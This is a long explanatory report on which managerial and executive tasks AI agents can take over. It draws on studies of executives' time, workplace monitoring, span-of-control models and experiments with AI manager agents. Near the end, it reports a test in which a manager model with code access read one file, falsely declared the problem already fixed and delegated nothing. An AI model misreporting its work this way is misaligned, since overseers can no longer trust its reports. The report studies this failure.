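# Which management and executive tasks AI agents can take over, and which resist automation

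## What managers and executives do, and which part is reactive

Management is the work of getting things done in an organisation, largely through other people. In *Simply Managing*, Henry Mintzberg (2013) defines a manager as the person responsible for an organisation or a unit in it, which includes the head nurse of a hospital ward as well as the head of a bank. Executives are the managers at the top, such as chief executives, who set goals as well as pursue them. Middle managers have bosses above them and managers or workers below.

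AI agents are language models with tools, memory and a goal, and they take sequences of actions without a person dictating each step. How much of a manager's work they can take over depends on what that work consists of. In 1916 the French industrialist Henri Fayol wrote that managers plan, organise, coordinate and control, and this was the standard description for much of the twentieth century. The list is hard to use. In *The Manager's Job*, Mintzberg asks which of the four verbs covers an executive who hears that a factory has burned down and tells the caller to find out whether a foreign subsidiary can supply the customers.

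### Watching managers work

As a doctoral student at MIT in the 1960s, Mintzberg attended a two-day conference on how computers would affect managers. The participants agreed that managerial work was "unprogrammed" but got little further, because nobody had a description of the work to reason from. He set out to write one, and published it in 1973 as *The Nature of Managerial Work*.

Mintzberg followed five chief executives for a week each. They ran a consulting firm, a teaching hospital, a school system, a technology company and a consumer goods manufacturer. Earlier researchers had asked managers to tick boxes in a diary. In *Structured Observation as a Method to Study Managerial Work*, Mintzberg objects that such diaries can only record the categories the researcher started with. So he recorded every call, meeting and piece of mail himself, noting its length, its purpose and who had started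 it, and developed his categories as he went.

In 202 hours of observation, 49% of the executives' activities lasted less than nine minutes and a tenth lasted more than an hour. Scheduled meetings still filled 59% of the time. One eighteen-minute meeting between two people covered fifteen topics. The executives started about a third of their conversations, while the other party started 57%. They sent 231 letters and memos, all but 25 of which answered or forwarded incoming mail. They spent 13% of their conversation time discussing strategy.

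Mintzberg's study covered only five executives, and one person did all the coding. But *Mintzberg was Right!*, a 1983 replication that used the same method on four top managers, supported the original in all its important dimensions. Tengblad (2006), in *Is there a 'New Managerial Work'?*, compared a later set of top executives with Mintzberg's and found a much larger workload, more time with subordinates in groups, and less fragmented days. The constant interruption Mintzberg observed may therefore reflect the period more than the job.

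Mintzberg (1971), in *Managerial Work*, derived ten roles in three groups from his observations, and OpenStax's *What are the roles that managers play in organizations?* describes each of them. The interpersonal roles are figurehead, who performs ceremonies; leader, who directs and motivates the people in the unit; and liaison, who keeps up contacts outside the chain of command. The informational roles are monitor, who gathers news, much of it gossip; disseminator, who passes some of it to subordinates; and spokesperson, who speaks for the unit to outsiders. The decisional roles are entrepreneur, who starts changes; disturbance handler, who reacts to conditions that nobody in the unit chose; resource allocator, who decides who gets money, equipment, labour and the boss's time; and negotiator, who bargains with employees, customers, suppliers and unions.

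Of Mintzberg's ten managerial roles, disturbance handling is plainly reactive, but so is much of the work in the other nine. For example, a spokesperson answers a journalist's question, and a resource allocator turns down a request. The roles classify work by its content, so finding out how much of it is reactive requires a different kind of measurement.

### How chief executives spend their time

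Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School tried to measure how chief executives spend their time. According to IESE Insight, they recruited chief executives who attended their workshop for new CEOs between 2006 and 2018, and tracked each one 24 hours a day, seven days a week, for thirteen weeks. McKinsey's *How do CEOs manage their time?* puts the total at 27 executives and 60,000 hours, which is roughly all their time over the thirteen weeks, including sleep.

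Associations Now (2018) reported that the executives averaged 37 meetings a week, which took up 72% of their working time. They spent 36% of their time in what Porter and Nohria call "reactive mode", dealing with issues as they came up. Moore (2018), in *12-Year Study of CEO Schedules Reveals Executives Need to Improve Their Time Management*, adds that they spent 61% of their time on face-to-face contact and 43% on matters that advanced their own agendas. Porter and Nohria argue that executives need meetings to give direction, win support and pick up the information that good decisions depend on.

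Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020), in *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, studied a far larger sample for a much shorter time. Interviewers phoned 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in six countries, or their assistants, every morning and evening for a week. In the morning they recorded what the executive planned to do that day, and in the evening what the executive had done, in fifteen-minute blocks. Just under 10% of planned activities did not happen. The interviewers also asked whether each activity was a response to an emergency, and emergencies accounted for 4% of the time.

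The gap between 36% and 4% probably comes mostly from what the researchers counted. A meeting scheduled a month ahead, at which the sales director explains a missed target, is not an emergency, but it is still a reaction to the missed target. The samples also differ. Half the firms in Bandiera and colleagues' study had 300 employees or fewer, and nobody has shown that their chief executives work like those who attend a Harvard workshop. Neither number measures the reactive share of management in general, but the 4% does suggest that most reacting happens inside scheduled meetings.

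Bandiera and colleagues studied whether the way chief executives spend their time is associated with how well their firms do. They ran the diaries through an algorithm that looks for activities that tend to occur together. It treats each executive as a mixture of two "pure" behaviours, weighted by an index *θ* between 0 and 1. The chance that any block of the executive's time holds a given activity is (1 − *θ*) times its probability under behaviour 0 plus *θ* times its probability under behaviour 1. Behaviour 0, which the researchers labelled "manager", is heavy on plant visits, suppliers and one-to-one meetings. Behaviour 1, labelled "leader", is heavy on meetings with other top executives and with several departments at once. Most executives fall somewhere between the two.

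Firms whose chief executives scored one standard deviation nearer the leader end of the index had 7% higher sales, after controls for labour, capital and other firm characteristics. It is harder to show that the executives caused the difference, but the researchers could follow 200 firms from before the appointment to after it. Productivity trends before the appointment did not predict which type of executive a firm would get, and the gain appeared only from the third year onward. A trial of a few months would have missed this gain in human executives, so it may also be too short to show whether an AI system can do the job.

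Bandiera and colleagues estimate that about half of firms need a leader. In their model, a firm's productivity is a baseline plus a bonus, which the firm gets only if its chief executive behaves in the way that firm requires. Leaders ran 34.7% of the firms, and about a quarter (25.6%) of the remaining 65.3% had a manager but needed a leader. So 51.4% of firms (0.347 + 0.653 × 0.256) needed a leader, and about 17% had the wrong type in charge. In the model, a mismatch lowers productivity by roughly 41%. These figures assume that no leader ever runs a firm that needs a manager.

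Bandiera and colleagues acknowledge that they observed behaviour and could not separate it from traits such as charisma. An AI agent could easily copy a leader's calendar, but an executive who did so without those traits might do worse than before.

### What makes management reactive

Reactive management has no standard definition. A workable one is management work that responds to something that has already happened, using an existing goal, rule or plan. Work must meet both conditions to count as reactive.

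When a nurse phones in sick, the head nurse has to fill the shift. This task is purely reactive because it responds to an event and the head nurse already knows what counts as a good answer, which is a qualified person on the ward, within the rules on hours. Reactive work can still be hectic. Mintzberg watched a Montreal head nurse, Fabienne Lavoie, call round to fill a vacancy while, within a few minutes, she also discussed a dressing with a surgeon, checked on a patient with a fever and talked to another patient's relative.

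A hostile takeover bid, in which a buyer tries to acquire a company against the wishes of its management, is also an event that requires a response. Much of that response is fully reactive. The board compares the price with its own valuation, checks its legal duties and looks for other buyers. But the company's existing goals may not settle whether it should stay independent when the price would please most shareholders today. The board then has to decide, and that part of the work is goal-setting, even though a sudden event forced it.

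An executive who decides to leave a market while sales there are still rising may be responding to a rival's prototype or a forecast. Every decision responds to something, so the definition of reactive work also requires that the decision follow from the existing plan. This one overturns the plan, which was to stay. If the company had a standing rule to quit any market where the forecast margin dropped below 5%, leaving would be reactive, and a junior analyst or a program could set it in motion. Someone would still have had to choose the 5% threshold earlier, and that choice would not have been reactive.

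The same distinction applies to ordinary days. Mintzberg describes a composite morning in which the head of the Antwerp office writes to complain that the treasurer won't release money for an anniversary celebration. The chief executive hears the treasurer out and writes back that he cannot interfere with the treasurer's decision. He was reacting to a complaint, and he left the decision as it was. Later he passes the medical department, sees that it is not using the space it has, and calls the controller to argue against building it a new wing. An observation prompted the call, but he used the call to challenge a plan.

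An organisation can therefore make more of its management work reactive by settling its goals and rules in advance. This matters for automation because reactive work provides a signal for a software agent to start and a standard against which someone can check the result.

Senior managers do reactive work too. When Mintzberg observed 29 managers for a day each in the 1990s, Norman Inkster, commissioner of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, was going through clips of the previous night's television news to head off embarrassing questions to his minister. Gord Irwin, a front-line manager in Banff National Park, was worrying about what a bigger car park at a ski hill would do to the environment. On those two days, at least, the more senior manager had the shorter time horizon. Reactive work can also be difficult and high in stakes, as the burned factory and the takeover bid show.

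### Tasks, jobs and layers

Forecasts about AI and managers often fail to distinguish between software taking over a task, a company cutting a job (the set of tasks one person does), and a company removing a whole layer of its hierarchy (delayering). Each can happen without the others.

In a hypothetical warehouse, 100 workers report to ten team leaders, who report to two managers. If a program takes over writing the shift rota, and that task filled a fifth of each team leader's week, the company can keep all ten leaders and have them spend the time on other work. Or it can keep eight, which raises their average span of control (the number of people who report directly to one manager) from 10 to 12.5. Either way, the layer of team leaders remains. To remove it, the company has to give each of the two managers fifty direct reports and have other people or software do the rest of the team leaders'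 work. This doesn't strictly require automation, and companies were cutting layers long before language models existed.

A manager's tasks are hard to list because they rarely come one at a time. Mintzberg found that people often said one thing to a chief executive in order to do another. Someone who shows the boss a layout may be asking for approval, and a boss who dislikes a report may be ordering a new one. A subordinate may drop off a reprint as an excuse to mention that a post is open in Los Angeles. If an agent handles the reprints, the boss saves a minute, but the company may lose the request. How often such losses matter is an empirical question, and some of these habits may not be worth keeping. In *Rounding out the Manager's Job*, Mintzberg criticised lists of managerial roles, including his own, because he thought scholars who break the job into pieces lose sight of how the pieces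 work together. A count of the tasks an agent can do is therefore limited evidence of how much of the job it can take over.

Each part of the job still has to be tested separately. Monitoring covers Mintzberg's monitor and disseminator roles, along with exceptions, which are problems that workers cannot resolve and pass upward. Coordination means dividing up work and making the pieces fit together. Allocation and prioritisation belong to the resource allocator role, and goal-setting belongs to the entrepreneur role, at least when the change is to the organisation's aims. Relationships cover the leader, liaison and figurehead roles and most of the negotiator role.

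The remaining component is accountability, which means being identifiably responsible for a decision, obliged to explain it, and liable to a penalty for it. It is not a separate role among Mintzberg's ten, and a time diary would not record it. It follows from his definition of a manager as the person responsible for a unit, and it stays with that person however much of the work others do.

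## Monitoring work and handling exceptions

In reactive management, a manager repeatedly collects signals about the work, compares them with a target, works out what caused any gap, and then either deals with the problem or passes it up to someone with more knowledge or authority. Suppose a warehouse worker has a target of 200 items an hour and has picked 150. The cause could be a broken conveyor, an aisle of heavy goods or a long chat with a friend, and each needs a different response.

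In many workplaces, software already does most of the work of collecting and comparing data, and most of it is much simpler than an AI agent. Finding the cause of an exception and choosing the response are harder to automate, because they depend on facts that nobody has recorded and on knowing when a rule shouldn't apply.

### What software already does

Amazon's warehouses have automated the early steps of monitoring about as thoroughly as any workplace. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of research with warehouse workers, including 16 interviews and a study of their online forums. Every item, shelf, container and staff badge carries a barcode, so most work is recorded as scans, which the system turns into a "rate", the number of tasks a worker completes per hour. According to workers on the forums, new pickers must handle over 200 items an hour,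 rising to 420 in peak season. After a few minutes without a scan, the system records "time off task", and one interviewee said that more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal.

This system doesn't register work that involves no scanning, so a worker who restocks packing stations or trains new colleagues appears idle until someone enters a code by hand. It also can't determine why scans have stopped. If a conveyor breaks down, the workers beside it miss their targets, and a manager has to ask what happened and correct the record. Cheon and Erickson call the manager in this role a "context prober", and they found that the outcome depended a lot on which manager it was. The system once logged an interviewee as being on a break for an hour. The managers accepted that this was wrong, which the interviewee attributed to getting on well with them. Cheon and Erickson heard mainly the workers'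 side, so their study can't show how often managers were right to doubt an excuse.

An AI agent could take over some of this diagnosis. It could check whether the conveyor stopped and whether everyone on the line stopped scanning at the same moment, then clear the flags without a conversation. It would have much less evidence if the worker had stopped to help a colleague who felt faint.

Ride-hailing platforms automate more of the monitoring and response, since there is no manager on the road. The app tracks the car by GPS, offers trips, collects passengers' ratings, and can lock out a driver whose rating drops too low. Drivers in earlier research said they had more control over people than over the machine. The warehouse workers Cheon and Erickson studied had the opposite experience and found the human managers less predictable than the machine.

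In call centres, software listens to calls and prompts workers to change their tone of voice while they are still talking, so it handles a small part of the response as well as the measurement. Employers also measure office work, though it produces fewer things worth counting. Scientific American cites a 2022 New York Times investigation, which found that eight of the ten largest private employers in the US tracked the productivity of individual workers, often in real time. Workers don't always know what the target is. *It's Always a Losing Game*, a study of workplace surveillance, describes a worker who learned from colleagues who had been disciplined that anyone whose productivity score fell below 85% risked removal from the project. The worker never found out how the software calculated the score.

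Language models are known to handle exceptions poorly. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) found that models stuck rigidly to a policy when people would have made an exception. Fine-tuning the models (training them further on examples) helped more than putting an ethical framework in the prompt. The biggest improvement came from examples that included people's reasons as well as their decisions, and models trained on these also did better on new kinds of scenario. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer ones have since replaced, so the rigidity may have eased. Models can also fail to apply a rule, as when an AI agent managing a real shop forgot its own attendance rule.

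The remedy in that study needs a record of how people handled past exceptions and why, which workers may not want to supply. In a survey experiment in *Labor as Capital*, workers who were told that their employer might use surveillance data to train AI models said they would be less willing to document their work and more likely to evade monitoring.

### How common algorithmic management is

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without AI, to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool. These ranged from software that draws up schedules to software that penalises poor performance.

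In an OECD survey, 90% of managers in the United States said their firms used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These numbers are high partly because the OECD defines the term broadly. It counts software that collects data on workers without processing it, so an electronic time clock would probably qualify.

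In the four European countries, 69% of managers reported tools that instruct workers and 67% reported tools that monitor them, but only 35% reported tools that evaluate them. Across all six countries, 23% of firms used software to reward good performance and 14% used it to sanction poor performance. The OECD suggests that regulation and the attitudes of firms and workers could explain the lower figures, and the law in some places does limit automated discipline. Firms have therefore automated the measurement of work much more readily than rewards and sanctions, though American firms are an exception and use tools for instruction, monitoring and evaluation at about the same rate.

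Managers who use these tools mostly like them, and 60% said the tools improved their decisions, although managers aren't the most reliable judges of that. Nearly two-thirds had at least one worry. The most common were unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%) and being unable to follow the software's logic (27%). Sixty per cent also said their job now called for more analytical skill, while 3% said it called for less.

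### What monitoring does to the work

Collecting more data sometimes improves the numbers without improving the work. Cheon and Erickson's interviewees described many tricks for raising their rates. A picker whose route is too spread out can log out of the scanner for five minutes until the system reassigns the route, then log back in to get a better one. A worker shelving ten identical books can scan one ten times and put them all away at once. Some workers ask a friend at the next station to scan an item for them while they go to the toilet. One worker also described managers editing time records to hide hours that would make their own throughput look bad.

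Not all of these tricks harm the company. Shelving ten books in one go may well be quicker, as long as the worker counts correctly. But a picker who logs out to avoid a bad route only passes it to a colleague, and the numbers the company uses to compare the two workers are then wrong.

American lorry drivers show a more dangerous version of the problem. They could work up to 14 hours a day and drive for up to 11 of them, and then had to take at least 10 hours off, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). The government made most carriers install electronic logging devices (ELDs) to record those hours, and expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes a year. In MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller write that the worst violations of the hours rule fell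 by about 36% soon after the mandate, and by more than 50% once the government enforced it strictly. But crashes did not fall. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that they rose 11.6% among the smallest carriers and 9% among those with two to 20 lorries.

The likely reason, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, is that drivers sped up to cover more miles in the hours they had. This wasn't a randomised experiment, and something else may have pushed up crashes in the same period. Still, unsafe driving rose most among small and medium-sized carriers that had not used the devices before, as one would expect if the devices were the cause. The government wanted fewer crashes but measured hours, and drivers complied with the hours limits.

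Monitoring can also drive people away. Cai, Luo and Wang (2025), in *Money or Monitoring*, ran a randomised experiment at a Chinese electric car factory, where people did the monitoring. They assigned 40% of 79 work stations, which averaged 2.7 workers each, to an extra weekly visit from a monitor for six weeks. During the visit the monitor filled in a form rating each worker, which added about eight minutes.

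The extra visits raised workers' monthly evaluation scores by 3.11 points, from a base of 81.3. Quality and safety improved, while production and hours worked did not change significantly. The team managers who gave the scores also logged the monitors' visits, so they knew which stations got extra visits and may have scored those workers generously. However, performance bonuses, which other staff decided, also rose. Workers at the extra-visit stations were also 12.5% less likely to be at the firm at the end of the year. *Money or Monitoring* estimates that recruiting and training their replacements cost more than the better work was worth.

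Monitoring worked better in Kenya. *Monitoring in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2024) examines privately owned commuter minibuses, whose owners normally can't see what their drivers do all day. The researchers fitted 255 minibuses with trackers and randomised which owners could see the data (UC Santa Cruz, 2024). Owners who could see it changed their contracts with drivers in ways that encouraged more effort and less risk to the vehicle. Their costs fell and their profits rose, but unsafe driving did not change. In a survey afterwards, 65% of drivers said the tracker made their job easier, and many of them mentioned the owner's trust (World Bank).

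The Kenyan owners gained because they used the data to offer a better deal. In the lorry case, nobody changed how drivers were paid, so they were under as much pressure to cover miles as before. An AI agent that monitors the data but can't renegotiate would be closer to the lorry case.

How employers explain monitoring can also affect performance. In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) randomised digital surveillance among workers in an online labour market and found no significant effect on average performance. But output fell when they introduced or removed the surveillance without telling workers how the decision related to their performance.

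There is less evidence on AI systems that measure work and also give feedback themselves. *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Worker Productivity* reports a large randomised field experiment in which sales workers had an AI supervisor. The lowest-ranked workers sold more effectively and dealt with customers more efficiently, but the highest-ranked workers became less productive, mostly because they dealt with customers less efficiently. If a company rolled the system out to everyone, losses among its best workers could cancel out the gains among its weakest.

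Workers may also dislike AI monitoring before they try it. In *Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026), 2,172 Dutch adults rated descriptions of workplaces that differed only in who monitored safety. They rated jobs with AI monitoring worse than jobs with human supervisors, even when people and AI monitored together. These jobs were hypothetical, though, and the Kenyan drivers' experience suggests that people can come to like a tracker once they have one.

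### How many people one manager can support

Monitoring turns up exceptions that somebody has to handle. "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions," wrote Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, in 1924. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains why companies work this way. Because it is often hard to tell in advance who knows the answer to a problem, it makes sense for workers to learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to a few specialists, who learn the rare ones.

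The model gives a formula for the span of control. Suppose each worker takes on one problem an hour and solves a share *z* of them without help. The worker then asks about the remaining share, 1 − *z*. If each question takes up *h* hours of the manager's time, each worker uses *h*(1 − *z*) hours of the manager's time per hour. The manager has one hour per hour to give, so the largest possible team is

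*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*)).

If a question takes the manager half an hour and workers solve 80% of problems themselves, one manager can support 10 workers. If they solve 90%, the manager gets half as many questions and can support 20. If each question also takes only a quarter of an hour, the manager can support 40.

An AI assistant could raise *z* by helping workers solve more problems, and an agent could lower *h* by gathering the relevant records before a question reaches the manager. When *z* is already high, a small increase lets one manager handle many more workers, which is why people sometimes predict enormous teams.

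But managers also do things for their people that don't depend on the number of questions. They coach them, for example, and find out how they are. The following extension is not part of Garicano's model. Suppose each worker also needs a fixed share *c* of the manager's time, whatever happens. The span becomes

*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*) + *c*).

Take *c* = 0.05, which is two hours per worker in a 40-hour week.

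| Time per question (*h*) | Share solved alone (*z*) | Span without coaching | Span with coaching (*c* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 40 | 13.3 |

Even if AI answered every question, the span could not exceed 20, because coaching 20 workers would take all of the manager's time. When each worker needs a fixed amount of the manager's time, the improvements that quadrupled the span only double it.

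Two other things could cancel the gain. If AI deals with the easy questions, those that still reach the manager will be harder and may take longer. If workers solve 90% of problems but each remaining question takes an hour instead of half an hour, the span without coaching is 10, the same as when they solved 80%. Monitoring software also adds questions of its own, including false alarms, which Amazon's managers spend part of their day clearing. If there are as many false alarms as real questions, and each takes as long to clear, a manager who could support ten workers can support only five.

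### AI that advises and AI that acts alone

In these examples the manager is still a person. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) extends Garicano's model to an economy in which AI can answer the questions, do the work, or both.

Each person in the model can solve a share *z* of problems alone, where *z* varies from 0 to 1. People either work alone or form firms in which one manager (a "solver") answers the questions of a team of workers. A manager who can solve 95% of problems, with *h* = 0.5, can support ten workers who each solve 80%. The firm then solves every problem that the manager can solve, so the eleven of them produce 9.5 units of output. Working separately, they would produce 8.95. The gain comes from using the manager's knowledge only on problems the workers can't solve.

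Ide and Talamàs model AI as a supply of agents that all have the same knowledge, and they compare two kinds. Advice-only AI can answer a worker's questions but can't do the work itself. Autonomous AI can do both, so it competes with workers as well as managers.

They illustrate the model with knowledge spread evenly across the population, *h* = 0.5, and an AI that can solve 85% of problems. These values give the wages below, where one solved problem is worth 1.

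| Share of problems the person can solve alone | Wage without AI | Wage with advice-only AI | Wage with autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

In Ide and Talamàs's model, the least knowledgeable person gains most from AI that can only give advice. They assume there is more computing power than people can use, so when AI can only give advice, some computing power goes unused and its price falls to zero. Someone who knows nothing can then ask the AI about every problem for free, solve 85% of them, and keep everything they earn.

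Autonomous AI is expensive by comparison, because an agent could earn 0.85 an hour working alone, and anyone who wants its advice has to pay for that lost output. Each question takes half an hour of the agent's time and so costs 0.425, which leaves the least knowledgeable person with the other 0.425.

The most knowledgeable person prefers autonomous AI. They can rent a team of 13.3 AI agents and answer the questions the agents can't, earning 2.00 after rent. With advice-only AI, they have no such team and must compete with a free adviser, so they earn less than they did before AI arrived. The person who knows exactly as much as the AI is worse off with either kind. With autonomous AI, they are interchangeable with an agent and earn what an agent costs.

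Total output is always higher with autonomous AI, because no computing power sits idle. A government that restricted AI to giving advice would therefore lower output, but it would also reduce inequality.

Advice-only and autonomous AI also affect managers differently. Before AI, the managers in this example are the roughly 24% of people who can solve more than 76% of problems. With advice-only AI, the share of managers falls below 2%, because most workers take their questions to the AI. With autonomous AI, nobody who knows less than the AI is a manager, so more than a third of the original managers go back to ordinary work. The remaining managers have larger teams.

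A weaker autonomous AI that can solve only 42.5% of problems has the opposite effect. It mostly replaces workers, and former workers become managers. The best managers switch to supervising AI agents, so the remaining workers take their questions to less knowledgeable people. The wage of the least knowledgeable person falls from 0.36 to 0.27. In the model, AI therefore creates management work if it knows as much as today's workers and removes it if it knows as much as today's managers.

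There is some evidence for both patterns. Ide and Talamàs point to studies in which AI assistants helped the least skilled workers most, for example in customer support. They also cite a study of American job adverts, in which postings for entry-level office jobs fell and postings for executives rose after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. That would fit a basic autonomous AI, but interest rates were also rising and may have reduced junior hiring more than executive hiring.

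These results assume that there is always more work than people and AI agents can handle. Without that assumption, Ide and Talamàs find that everyone who knows less than the AI would be unemployed. The results also assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, that firms have at most two layers, so a question can go up only once, and that the AI can't solve everything. If it could, the most knowledgeable people would lose too. Finally, questions can't take up too much of a manager's time, or autonomous AI may harm the people at the top (in the example, the limit is *h* = 0.75).

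The model's most important assumption for managers is that their whole job is answering questions. Workers in the model always know when they have failed to solve a problem, and they always ask. A real AI agent may get something wrong without noticing and so not ask, which means someone has to check its work. If checking takes 5% of a manager's time per agent, the best manager in the example can supervise eight agents instead of 13.3. At the same rent, they would bring in 1.2, less than the 1.58 they earned by managing people.

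## Assigning work and coordinating teams

The organisation researchers Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston defined coordination as managing dependencies between activities. For example, a designer cannot lay out a brochure until someone has written the text, two product teams may need the same laboratory in the same week, and parts that two engineers design separately have to fit together. If activities did not affect one another, a manager could simply assign the tasks and collect the results.

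Dependencies take up managers' time because the number of possible ones grows much faster than the team. Twelve people have 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 possible pairwise links, but only 11 if everything passes through one of them. If each link takes half an hour a week from both people on it, the team spends 66 hours a week on 66 links but only 11 hours on 11. With 11 links, the person in the middle spends five and a half hours a week on them, while everyone else spends half an hour. In a team of 40, the person in the middle would spend 19.5 hours, which is why large teams tend to split and add another layer of managers. The example exaggerates the saving, since few teams need all 66 links, and it ignores the errors introduced when a message goes through a third person.

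### Block's plan to replace the hierarchy

Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, thinks AI can take over the job of middle managers. He and Roelof Botha of the venture capital firm Sequoia set out the plan in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* on 31 March 2026, weeks after Block cut about 40% of its staff, as Munis (2026) reported in Fortune.

Dorsey and Botha argue that a hierarchy is a way of routing information. A leader can manage between three and eight people, so a large organisation needs many layers, and each layer slows information down. Spotify, Zappos and the games company Valve all tried flatter structures. Spotify drifted back to conventional management as it grew, Zappos lost many of its staff, and Valve's model proved hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. They conclude that until now companies had no other way to route information that was powerful enough to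 replace hierarchy.

Block's replacement is a "company world model". Its staff work mostly online, which leaves records of their decisions, code, designs and discussions. An AI system uses these records to keep a current picture of what people are building, what is stuck and where resources are going. Anyone can consult it without waiting for a manager to pass on the news. A similar model of customers uses data from the payments Block handles. Software then combines Block's products for a particular customer, for instance by offering a restaurant a short loan before a seasonal dip in its takings. If the software can't meet a customer's need because Block lacks the product, that product goes on the list of things to build.

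People would fill three kinds of role. Specialists would build and run the systems. "Directly responsible individuals" would own a problem, such as merchants leaving, for perhaps 90 days, with authority to call on several teams. "Player-coaches" would help other people develop while still doing technical work of their own. People would also handle new kinds of situations and make decisions that involve ethics or could sink the company. Block would remove the permanent middle layer and the work of relaying information, but people with other job titles would still do much of what managers do, including setting priorities and looking after staff.

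Dorsey and Botha expect parts of the system to break before they work. In May, Block (2026) credited its new tools with faster execution, but that claim comes from the company's own account of a talk at an investor conference.

The main objection to the plan is that middle managers change the information they pass on, and that companies need them to. According to Clutterbuck CMI, a coaching firm, managers have traditionally explained to the top what front-line staff are seeing and turned strategy into guidance for daily work, though the firm suspects that this now takes too long. Managers also protect their staff from senior managers who want to interfere, and filter out noise, according to a 2012 blog post, *On the theory of the pathological firm*. The post cites executives who were removing this filter from their companies while adding staff to their own private offices to do the filtering.

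AI can probably do much of the interpreting, since language models summarise well and can rewrite a strategy for each team. Pushing back is harder for AI. A manager who tells the chief executive that a deadline is impossible may know that two engineers are exhausted and a third is looking for another job. A system that reads records won't find this because nobody has written it down, and staff may write down even less if they know the chief executive can see everything. A world model would also make it easier for senior managers to interfere, because they could see the details of every project.

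In *AI agents need middle managers too*, Lee (2026) agrees that roles built to move information must change once moving it costs almost nothing, but argues that companies using many agents still need someone to coordinate them. The coordinator could be a manager agent, an AI agent that divides up work, assigns it to people or other agents, and follows up on it.

### Why a plain list beat a manager agent

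*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator for testing manager agents on 20 projects, such as a marketing campaign, an airline launch and a university's accreditation. Each project is a graph of tasks and the dependencies between them. The workers are AI agents and simulated people with different skills, and a simulated client has preferences about cost, speed and quality. The manager can see the graph and the messages, but it may not see the client's preferences or the contents of the work unless it asks.

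All the managers ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. At each step, the first looked at the graph, reasoned about it and chose from a set of actions that included splitting a task, adding a dependency, assigning work and sending a message. The second read the project once, assigned every task to the most suitable worker and stopped. The third chose actions at random, as a baseline. Masters and colleagues ran each project five times.

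Each team received two scores from 0 to 1. The goal completion score depended on the deliverables the team produced, with more points for the important ones. The constraint adherence score was zero if the team broke a hard rule, and otherwise dropped with each lesser violation.

| Manager | Goal completion | Constraint adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Step by step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
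| Assigns everything at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The manager that sent out all the work in the first step and then did nothing reached more of the goals than the one that kept managing. It was also much faster in 16 of the 20 projects, finishing the marketing campaign 83 simulated hours sooner. The step-by-step manager took 46.9 hours on average, largely because tasks that people had to do held up everything after them. Sending out all the work at once reduced these waits.

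The manager may have caused some of the waiting itself, because each dependency it adds to a project graph can make a task wait for another. Over all its runs, the step-by-step GPT-5 manager added 234 dependencies, while an older model, GPT-4.1, added nine. GPT-5 still beat GPT-4.1 on goal completion, so its planning had some value, but neither model did better on constraints or client communication.

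Supervision helped in projects with many documents and checks, such as contract negotiation, where the step-by-step manager scored 0.579 on constraints and the one-off manager scored 0.419. In launches and campaigns, which involved more work and fewer checks, the one-off manager led on goal completion by an average of 0.373. A company could use both approaches, sending out most of the work immediately and reserving a manager's attention for the steps that carry legal or regulatory risk.

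Language models scored the work and simulated the people, so these results are weak evidence of how real staff would respond to an AI manager. The constraint score is also too high for idle managers, since the random one finished none of its tasks and still scored 0.432. GPT-5 has several successors, and a stronger model might intervene more usefully. The experiment does show that a manager agent can do worse than a plain list of assignments, so tests of such agents should include that comparison.

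### When one model can direct another

Liu's *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) tested whether one AI model can direct another on software tasks, where it is easier to check the work. The tasks were 200 reported problems in open-source Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix has to pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as manager without access to the code and directed GPT-5-mini, a weaker and cheaper model that could open it.

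The manager read the problem and sent the worker up to three questions about the code. After reading the answers, the manager could ask more. It then wrote a plan, the worker carried it out, and the manager approved the result or sent back corrections. The token usage figures below are estimates. Tokens are the fragments of text that models process.

| Arrangement | Problems solved | Strong-model tokens per problem | Weak-model tokens per problem |
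|---|---|---|---|
| Strong manager directs weak worker | 62% | 6,600 | 60,000 |
| Strong model works alone | 60% | 30,000 | 0 |
| Strong model only reviews weak worker | 53% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Weak model works alone | 51% | 0 | 15,000 |

The two-point difference is four problems out of 200, so the directed pair matched the strong model but did not clearly beat it. The pair used about a fifth of the expensive tokens. Review alone added almost nothing. The gain came from the questions and the plan, before the worker changed any code.

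GPT-5-mini, the weak model, gained nothing from being managed by another GPT-5-mini. On a subset of 50 problems, the pair solved 21, while one working alone solved 22. Liu takes this as evidence that management without a gap in ability does harm, but a difference of one problem is too small to show that. The manager did waste tokens, since the pair used five times as many as the model working alone.

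The weak manager wrote plausible plans that named nonexistent files, and the worker followed them. When Liu let a manager open the code in early tests, it would read one file, declare the problem already fixed and delegate nothing. It solved at most one of five test problems with that access, but three when it had no access and could ask follow-up questions. Another manager created 317 exploration tasks for a single problem and crashed the system. Even strong models wrote briefs that were too detailed ("read these lines of this file") or too vague ("fix the bug").

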